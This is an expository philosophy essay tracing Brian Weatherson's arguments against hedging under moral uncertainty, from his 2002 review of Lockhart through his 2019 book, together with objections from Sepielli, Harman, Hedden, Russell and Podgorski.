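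They also give an example in which an agent can be guided only by whether acts are right or wrong. She has to press one of two buttons, A or B. On one moral theory, pressing either is right. On another, pressing A is right and pressing B is wrong, and she knows nothing about why. She should press A, which seems to require a desire to avoid wrongdoing as such. Weatherson could reply that she may just want to avoid hurting or cheating anyone, and suspect that pressing B would do something like that. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* argues that philosophers in this debate have overlooked a third, "non-specific" reading of "desire to do what's right", besides the de re and de dicto readings. A general wish to avoid hurting people, with no particular act in mind and no thought of rightness, might be an example.

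MacAskill and colleagues take a better argument from the philosopher James Dreier. When a moral agent comes to see an act as wrong, she should begin to care about whatever she now thinks makes it wrong. Weatherson's use of Smith makes this change a problem for him. If Smith is right, a moral judgement can itself change what a rational person is motivated to do, without a de dicto desire. But then Jane's new belief should have made her care more about the neediest patient, and if it didn't do so enough, she was to that extent irrational or weak-willed. If the externalists are right, the change requires a separate desire. The de dicto desire is the obvious candidate, and a person without it may be unable to correct her concerns when she discovers that she has been wrong. On either view, Jane seems open to some criticism.

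Weatherson could avoid this problem by denying that people's concerns ought to follow their moral beliefs when those beliefs are false. People can come to care about animals by noticing that they suffer, without first judging anything to be right or wrong. And perhaps it was good that a bad argument had so little effect on Jane's concern for her friend. This position is consistent and fits the normative externalism he later defended. But he does not argue for it in the review, and it does not follow from the charge of fetishism alone.

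### Bad motives and false norms

Sepielli also argues that even if hedging did involve a bad motive, this would not make norms that recommend hedging false. We don't tell people to refrain from an otherwise advisable act because they would do it for a bad motive. If we did, a person might reason that she should do B because she would do A from a bad motive, and Sepielli thinks this would be a more twisted fetishism than the one his critics object to. He doesn't think the motive is good evidence against the norm either. If people could never follow any practical norm without being fetishistic, that would be regrettable, but it would not show that every practical norm is false.

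This seems right, but it barely weakens the 2002 argument. Weatherson looks there for something that could give Lockhart's rule its force, finds only the de dicto desire, and says that nobody has to have it. He does not infer that the rule is false because people who follow it have a bad motive. Calling the desire a fetish makes it easier to believe that nobody has to have it, but the argument would work just as well if it were a perfectly good desire that people were free to do without.

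A reason to think that the rule has force whatever people want would damage the argument. Sepielli's main reason is that people need norms to guide them when they are morally uncertain, and only norms that are sensitive to their uncertainty can do this. He supports it with the intuition that sometimes the right response to moral doubt is to think more. When researchers disagree about the health effects of the nutrient DHA, those with the wrong view ought to do more research. In a sense, so should those with the right view, because nobody has yet established what the effects are. Sepielli thinks the same is true of moral questions, such as whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Weatherson agreed in 2014 that moral deliberation is good practice, and described it as an attempt to systematise and reconcile our values. Sepielli replies that this may explain how people can deliberate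 without fetishism, but not why the uncertainty itself makes it right for them to deliberate.

The same point applies to Jane. If she had an hour to spare, she would be well advised to think the stranger's argument over before acting on it, whether or not the stranger was right. This advice does not obviously depend on her wanting to do right de dicto. If that is right, at least one practical "should" depends on moral uncertainty but not on that desire. But Lockhart needs more than this, because a person can have good reason to think harder about a moral view without having to give it any weight in what she does today.

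## What the later case against hedging keeps, drops and adds

Weatherson later argued for a stronger claim, that the mere chance of a moral view being true should not change what anyone does. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014) he accepts what Moller had called the "extreme view", that it is always permissible to take moral risks. The 2019 book *Normative Externalism* builds this into a general theory, on which people should live up to the correct principles rather than their own. Weatherson's 2002 review of Lockhart does not contain this framework, the name "externalism" or the regress argument he later used. In it he attacks only one rule, which he says needs "further clarification and defence", and does not claim that every rule for moral uncertainty fails.

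Much of the material carries over to 2014. Meat and abortion are still the main examples and Lockhart is still a target, but Weatherson now relies more on Smith's charge of fetishism. In 2002 he objected to people who often act from a desire to do right as such. By 2014 he thinks this desire should play no part in anyone's motivation, though he says his argument needs only the weaker claim that it should not be the sole motive. The stronger claim is awkward for him, since we admire people who make great sacrifices and say they did so because it was the right thing to do. He has to say that something else moves them, such as justice or a promise, even if they cannot name it.

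The biggest change is that Martha and Agnes replace Jane, who defies a moral view she has come to believe. Martha wants a steak, and Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant, wants an abortion. Both have read the philosophical literature and are almost sure that what they want to do is permissible, and Weatherson stipulates that they are right. Each also has an alternative that she is certain is permissible, and her only reason to choose it would be the small chance that she is mistaken. The only wrong they could be doing is acting recklessly, so their cases are a better test of hedging than Jane's. But they follow their own best judgement, so their cases cannot show that people may act against theirs. Weatherson thinks people should act on the moral truth, and Martha and Agnes happen to be close to it. He does not excuse them on the grounds that they are nearly certain.

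### The "Might" Argument

Weatherson sets out the case for playing safe with a gap in it:

1. Eating the steak, or having the abortion, might be morally wrong.
2. Eating vegetables, or continuing the pregnancy, is definitely permissible.
3. *Missing premise.*
4. So Martha should not eat the steak, and Agnes should not have the abortion.

He means to reject only this argument for vegetarianism and against abortion. The argument doesn't apply to lawmakers, who take a serious moral risk if they restrict people's liberty without good reason. He also doesn't object to arguments from factual risk. For example, someone who thinks that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and that cows might have souls, acts immorally if she eats beef anyway.

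The simplest candidate for the missing premise is a principle Weatherson calls ProbWrong: if one option might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. Suppose a diner is certain of ProbWrong, certain that eating vegetables is permissible, and has credence 0.95 that eating meat is, and knows that she has these attitudes. She can deduce that eating meat is wrong, because she has some doubt about it and none about the vegetables. Her credence that eating meat is permissible should therefore be 0, not 0.95. If she accepts ProbWrong and knows her own mind, she can coherently be certain that eating meat is permissible or certain that it is wrong, but nothing in between. Weatherson finds this absurd, since these are hard questions and it is coherent to be unsure of the answers.

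The contradiction arises because, under ProbWrong, an act that *might be* wrong *is* wrong. Under Lockhart's rule, choosing such an act is *irrational*, and the diner can be certain that eating meat is irrational while still being fairly sure that it is permissible. The second level of moral obligation that MacAskill and colleagues suggest avoids the contradiction in the same way, provided the two levels stay distinct.

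Weatherson replies that the intuitions behind principles like Lockhart's really support ProbWrong. He also thinks it sounds wrong to call Martha irrational but not at all immoral. He declines to examine the alternatives one at a time, because he thinks another would appear each time he rejected one. His treatment is rather quick, and the review is more useful on this point. There he uses Jane's case to argue that someone can break Lockhart's rule without being irrational, whereas in the 2014 paper he mostly tries to remove the motivation for looking for such a rule.

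### Arsenic and art galleries

That motivation comes from cases like Carla's. She is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it contains sweetener, but she kept arsenic in a similar bottle last week and is not certain she threw it out. Weatherson agrees that it would be seriously wrong for her to use what is in the bottle, even though it is in fact sweetener. If Carla must not risk poisoning people, it seems Martha must not risk doing something equally bad.

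Weatherson thinks Martha is more like Bob. Bob has a colleague who believes that only personal love and the appreciation of beauty make a life go well. Bob is fairly sure this is false, and Weatherson stipulates that it is, but Bob respects the colleague and has some doubt. On his way home, Bob skips an art gallery and takes a slightly shorter walk. The art there is beautiful, but it doesn't move him and he has nothing more to learn from it. Weatherson thinks Bob is perfectly rational, though Bob has made a mistake if he should always protect whatever might be part of his welfare.

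The explanation depends on distinguishing two claims that are easy to confuse. Weatherson accepts that, given what Bob's welfare actually consists in (health, happiness and friendship, in this example), it is irrational for him to risk it for nothing. He rejects the claim that it is irrational for Bob to risk his welfare *whatever it turns out to be*, and only this second claim implies that Bob should visit the gallery. To go, Bob would need to want a good life as such, just as Martha would need to care about morality as such to refuse the steak.

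Bob's case may be persuasive partly because he has so little to lose. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that only pleasure makes a life go well, and a surgeon offers her an operation that would give her slightly more pleasure but leave her unable to love anyone. Accepting seems rash, even if her theory of welfare is true. Weatherson could say that she already values love and would refuse for its sake. But then a person can sensibly value things that don't matter in themselves on the theory she thinks most likely, which is close to what Sepielli says about Martha and the cow.

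Moller offers a different analogy, in which Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans. His ten ethics advisers all agree that plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Weatherson agrees that this looks terrible, but thinks moral risk is the wrong explanation. A dean has a duty to take his committee seriously, and the four advisers may know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't. Weatherson removes these features by supposing that everyone agrees about the plans' effects and about which moral tests each plan passes. Plan A fails only Kant's categorical imperative, and the four advisers are Kantians. Weatherson thinks Frank can ignore them in that version. This is his best case against hedging, because the disagreement seems remote from anything Frank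 should care about. It's less clear that Frank could ignore advisers who agreed on every fact about, say, an experiment on animals but disagreed about how much the animals' pain matters.

*Normative Externalism* (2019) has a further example, which Bruce Russell describes in his review. A woman is unsure whether a mid- to late-term abortion is like murdering a small child. She can help her friend get one, report the friend to the authorities, or do nothing. Doing nothing avoids both possible catastrophes, and if her doubt were about the facts, Weatherson would tell her to play it safe. But because her doubt is about morality, he thinks she should either help or report her friend, depending on which is actually right. The doctor with one vial of medicine and two patients, from MacAskill and colleagues, also chooses between a safe compromise and two moral gambles, and in that case the compromise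 looks clearly best. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field argues that the particular features of the cases can explain away such apparent differences between moral and factual uncertainty.

### The regress

Externalism seems to leave people without guidance. Telling someone to do the right thing doesn't help if she doesn't know what it is. Weatherson, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, replies that his opponents face the same problem one level up. He imagines an agent with four options. Option A is in fact right, but she thinks it horrible. She divides her credence among three moral theories, which score the other options as follows, where a score below 0 means the act is impermissible.

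| | Theory X (0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(The paper's online text gives D an expected value of −2, but the scores yield 0.5 × −1 + 0.1 × −5 = −1. The ranking is the same.)

Under Lockhart's simple rule she should choose B, and under Sepielli's advice to maximise expected value she should choose D. She can't decide between them, so she adopts her own rule of never doing what a plausible theory of moral uncertainty ranks last. A would come last under both Lockhart's rule and Sepielli's, so she must already have set it aside. Of the remaining options, her rule excludes D, which is least likely to be permissible, and B, which has the lowest expected value. She chooses C, which neither Lockhart's rule nor Sepielli's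 recommends. If Lockhart or Sepielli criticises her, he holds her to a standard that she sincerely rejects, which is what they object to in externalism. Weatherson concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist".

The example is a little unfair to Lockhart, because his first amendment would also favour D, but people do disagree about such rules. *Normative Externalism* adds that it can be hard to know what one's own principles require. Should a person then do what her principles actually require, or what she thinks they require? Weatherson thinks both answers lead to problems.

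The regress shows that no theory can guide someone who doubts every theory, including that one. But a rule would still help someone who is torn over abortion yet confident about how to handle such doubt. The regress also shows that Lockhart can't dismiss externalism merely because it judges people by standards they may not accept.

### Hypocrites and Huckleberry Finn

People like Jane, who act against their moral beliefs, return in 2014 as an objection. Suppose a man is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway, and it turns out to be permissible. He has done nothing wrong, but something seems amiss. Weatherson calls him a hypocrite. Huckleberry Finn is a hypocrite in the same sense, yet Weatherson thinks Huck is beyond reproach because he acts to secure Jim's freedom, which is a great good. The meat-eater acts for a tastier lunch, and giving up on morality for such a trivial,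 selfish gain reveals a bad character.

By this test Jane belongs with Huck, since comforting a sick friend is neither trivial nor selfish. But the test also shows that Jane was a convenient example to choose in 2002. Like Jane, the lucky meat-eater breaks Lockhart's rule and does something permissible that he expects to satisfy his desires, but he lacks her good motive. If Weatherson had used him in the review instead, readers would have been less willing to agree that nobody could criticise him.

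Weatherson concedes that acting against one's moral beliefs can be a fault, but he denies that Martha's small doubt makes her slightly hypocritical, which might have supported Lockhart. He distinguishes doing what you disvalue, doing what you *believe* is less valuable, and doing what you have *some credence* is less valuable. He calls the first hypocrisy and says that the second seems similar, but he sees no reason to extend the charge to the third, which is all that Martha does. He also doesn't need a rule that tracks people's opinions about hypocrisy, since on his account a person can be a hypocrite while sincerely thinking that she isn't one.

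The 2019 book drops even this criticism and denies that hypocrisy is a vice. According to Russell, Weatherson argues that we wish very bad people, such as Robespierre, had been more hypocritical and failed to live up to their principles. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes the book's view that people should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own". The change may be smaller than it appears, because in 2014 the selfish meat-eater's act was a *sign* of bad character, and it could still be that even if hypocrisy is not itself a vice.

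Russell suggests a compromise in which hypocrisy is a vice only when a person betrays good principles. Similarly, a promise to do something horrendous may create no duty, though other promises do. This would clear Huck and Robespierre of the vice, and Jane too, since her new principle was false.

### The review's two closing questions

Weatherson ended the 2002 review with two questions that he thought Lockhart's approach raised. The first was how coming to think that eating meat is *probably* permissible affects a person's motivation, and how it should. The second was whether anyone can even have the attitude that it is probably permissible if moral attitudes are more like desires than beliefs, as some expressivists suggest.

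In 2014 Weatherson answers the question about motivation by arguing that a person's credences about value can change without changing what she values. He adapts an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which Annie values her close relationship with her brother Jack. Some evidence slightly raises her credence that he did something horrible, though she remains fairly sure that he is innocent. She would not value the relationship if he did it, yet she reasonably values it as much as before. So a small rise in Martha's credence that cows matter morally need not make her value them at all.

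Annie's case is persuasive, but she doubts a fact about Jack, not a moral claim. Weatherson insists elsewhere that factual and moral doubt work differently, so he needs a reason to think they are alike here. The example also concerns only a small change, whereas the review's question was about what is more probable than not. If the evidence made Jack as likely to be guilty as innocent, it would be odd for Annie to feel exactly as she did before.

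Weatherson answers the question about expressivism less directly. He wants moral doubt to affect decisions differently from factual doubt, which suggests that moral claims are not ordinary claims of fact. But he also wants the moral facts to matter more than anyone's beliefs about them. He thinks a sophisticated expressivist can consistently say both, because on that view talk of "moral facts" commits us to very little. He would like his theory to be compatible with robust moral realism too, but admits he doesn't know how to show this. None of this explains what partial moral belief could be for an expressivist. The question becomes harder if credences about value are independent of valuing, because an expressivist then can't explain a change in someone's moral credence simply as a change in how much she values something.

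### Harman and Hedden

Two other philosophers supplied arguments that the review lacks. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) uses "Uncertaintism" for the view that a person's moral credences are crucial to what she should do. On this view, someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. But people are blameworthy only if they do what, given their state of mind, they shouldn't, so Uncertaintism implies that such a person is blameless. Harman thinks this is plainly false of Max, a mafioso who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people, because Max's knowledge that he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

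Harman holds that what a person should do usually depends on her beliefs about non-moral facts, not on her moral beliefs. A police officer at a shooting range should not fire if there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. But suppose a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he has credence 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Under Uncertaintism, he should break his promise if the wrong would be grave enough. Harman thinks, plausibly, that his daughter could rightly resent this.

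Harman holds that false moral views do not excuse people, and acknowledges that this is controversial. Weatherson supports Harman's view by contrasting two cases. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, where the food makes her spouse very sick. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, because he thinks this is right. When they learn of their mistakes, Hannah has no reason to reproach herself, but Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed.

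Lockhart could accept this and reply that his "should" is about rationality, not blame. Max might be rational, given his beliefs, and still be to blame for murder. Harman's argument therefore works best if the rule is a moral one, while the review's argument about desires is needed if it is a rule of rationality.

Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues against the project on different grounds. MITE stands for "maximise intertheoretic expectation", the general form of Lockhart's expected-rightness idea. One of Hedden's objections gives a numerical example of the problem of comparing total with average utilitarianism. In it, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If the two theories' scores are simply total and average happiness, MITE recommends the policy even if one's credence in the total view is little more than one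 in 12 billion.

Hedden also argues that MITE cannot represent theories on which some good acts go beyond duty. If giving to charity is scored above saving the money, giving becomes a requirement, though on such a theory it is optional. If the two are scored equally, the slightest credence in a mildly egoistic theory that ranks saving higher makes saving a requirement, even for someone who is almost certain that giving is the better act.

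More tentatively, Hedden doubts that we need any "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty. We want one that depends on factual uncertainty because we often can't know the facts, because people need guidance, and because ignorance of fact excuses. Moral truths may be different if people can in principle discover them by reflection. Even if moral ignorance does excuse, that doesn't show that we need an "ought" that depends on it. A brutal upbringing can also excuse a person's violence, though there is no sense in which that person ought to have been violent.

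Sepielli argued that moral doubt gives people reason to think harder. Hedden agrees that they have this reason but says it comes from the true moral theory, under which people should usually deliberate because doing so makes them more likely to act well. Hedden also argues that people who act against their moral judgement should have acted on it if it was true and should not have held it if it was false. On this view, Jane's mistake was to believe the stranger.

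### Objections from Russell and Podgorski

Russell thinks the 2019 book overlooks a middle position. Weatherson offers a choice between following principles that a person merely thinks her evidence supports, which could vindicate fanatics, and following principles that it really supports, which is already a form of externalism. Russell proposes instead that people are blameless if they do the best they can with the evidence they have and should have. Robespierre fails this test because he ignored the evidence in front of him. But Huck could pass it even if he weighed what his elders taught him against his friendship with Jim and wrongly turned Jim in. This is a plausible account of when people who act on false moral beliefs have an excuse. But it doesn't show that Jane must follow Lockhart's rule, because her visit was right and she needs no excuse for it.

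Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* presents a more serious difficulty. An honest angel who knows what is good gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows from the squeal inside that it contains one of two creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On Theory A, which is true, releasing an azzip has value 1 and releasing a buzzip has value −2. Theory B reverses these values. Since she doesn't know which theory is true, she has no idea which creature the angel has brought, but she should obviously open the box. If a devil brings her a box and honestly promises something very bad, she just as obviously shouldn't open it.

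Any theory based only on Heloise's factual uncertainty must imply the same verdict about both boxes, whatever values it uses. In both cases, she has credence 0.5 in each creature, so by the true theory's values, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −2 = −0.5, and she should leave it shut. MITE, in its standard form, fails in the same way, but its defenders can repair it by using her credence in each creature *on the supposition that* a given theory is true. If Theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip. The angel's box then scores 1 and the devil's −2.

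Externalists might try a similar repair, using Heloise's credences conditional on whichever theory is true. That works for the boxes but fails in other cases. Podgorski describes a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays on whatever she judges the worthiest cause. Someone who urgently needs to find her is 99% sure that the worthiest cause is revolution and that she is therefore at a communist meeting. If the worthiest cause is actually helping the poor, the repaired theory could imply that he should go to a homeless shelter, where he is almost sure she isn't.

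Podgorski thinks Weatherson's best reply is to insist that Heloise should be moved by what might be in the box, such as suffering, and not by the thought that opening it would be good. Weatherson could appeal to Huck, who does well to ignore his beliefs about what is right. Podgorski answers that Huck's case shows at most that such beliefs should not be a person's only guide. To defend leaving the angel's box shut, Weatherson would have to say that such beliefs should not guide Heloise at all, even when she knows they are true. Jane, by contrast, had only a false belief she had picked up on the subway.
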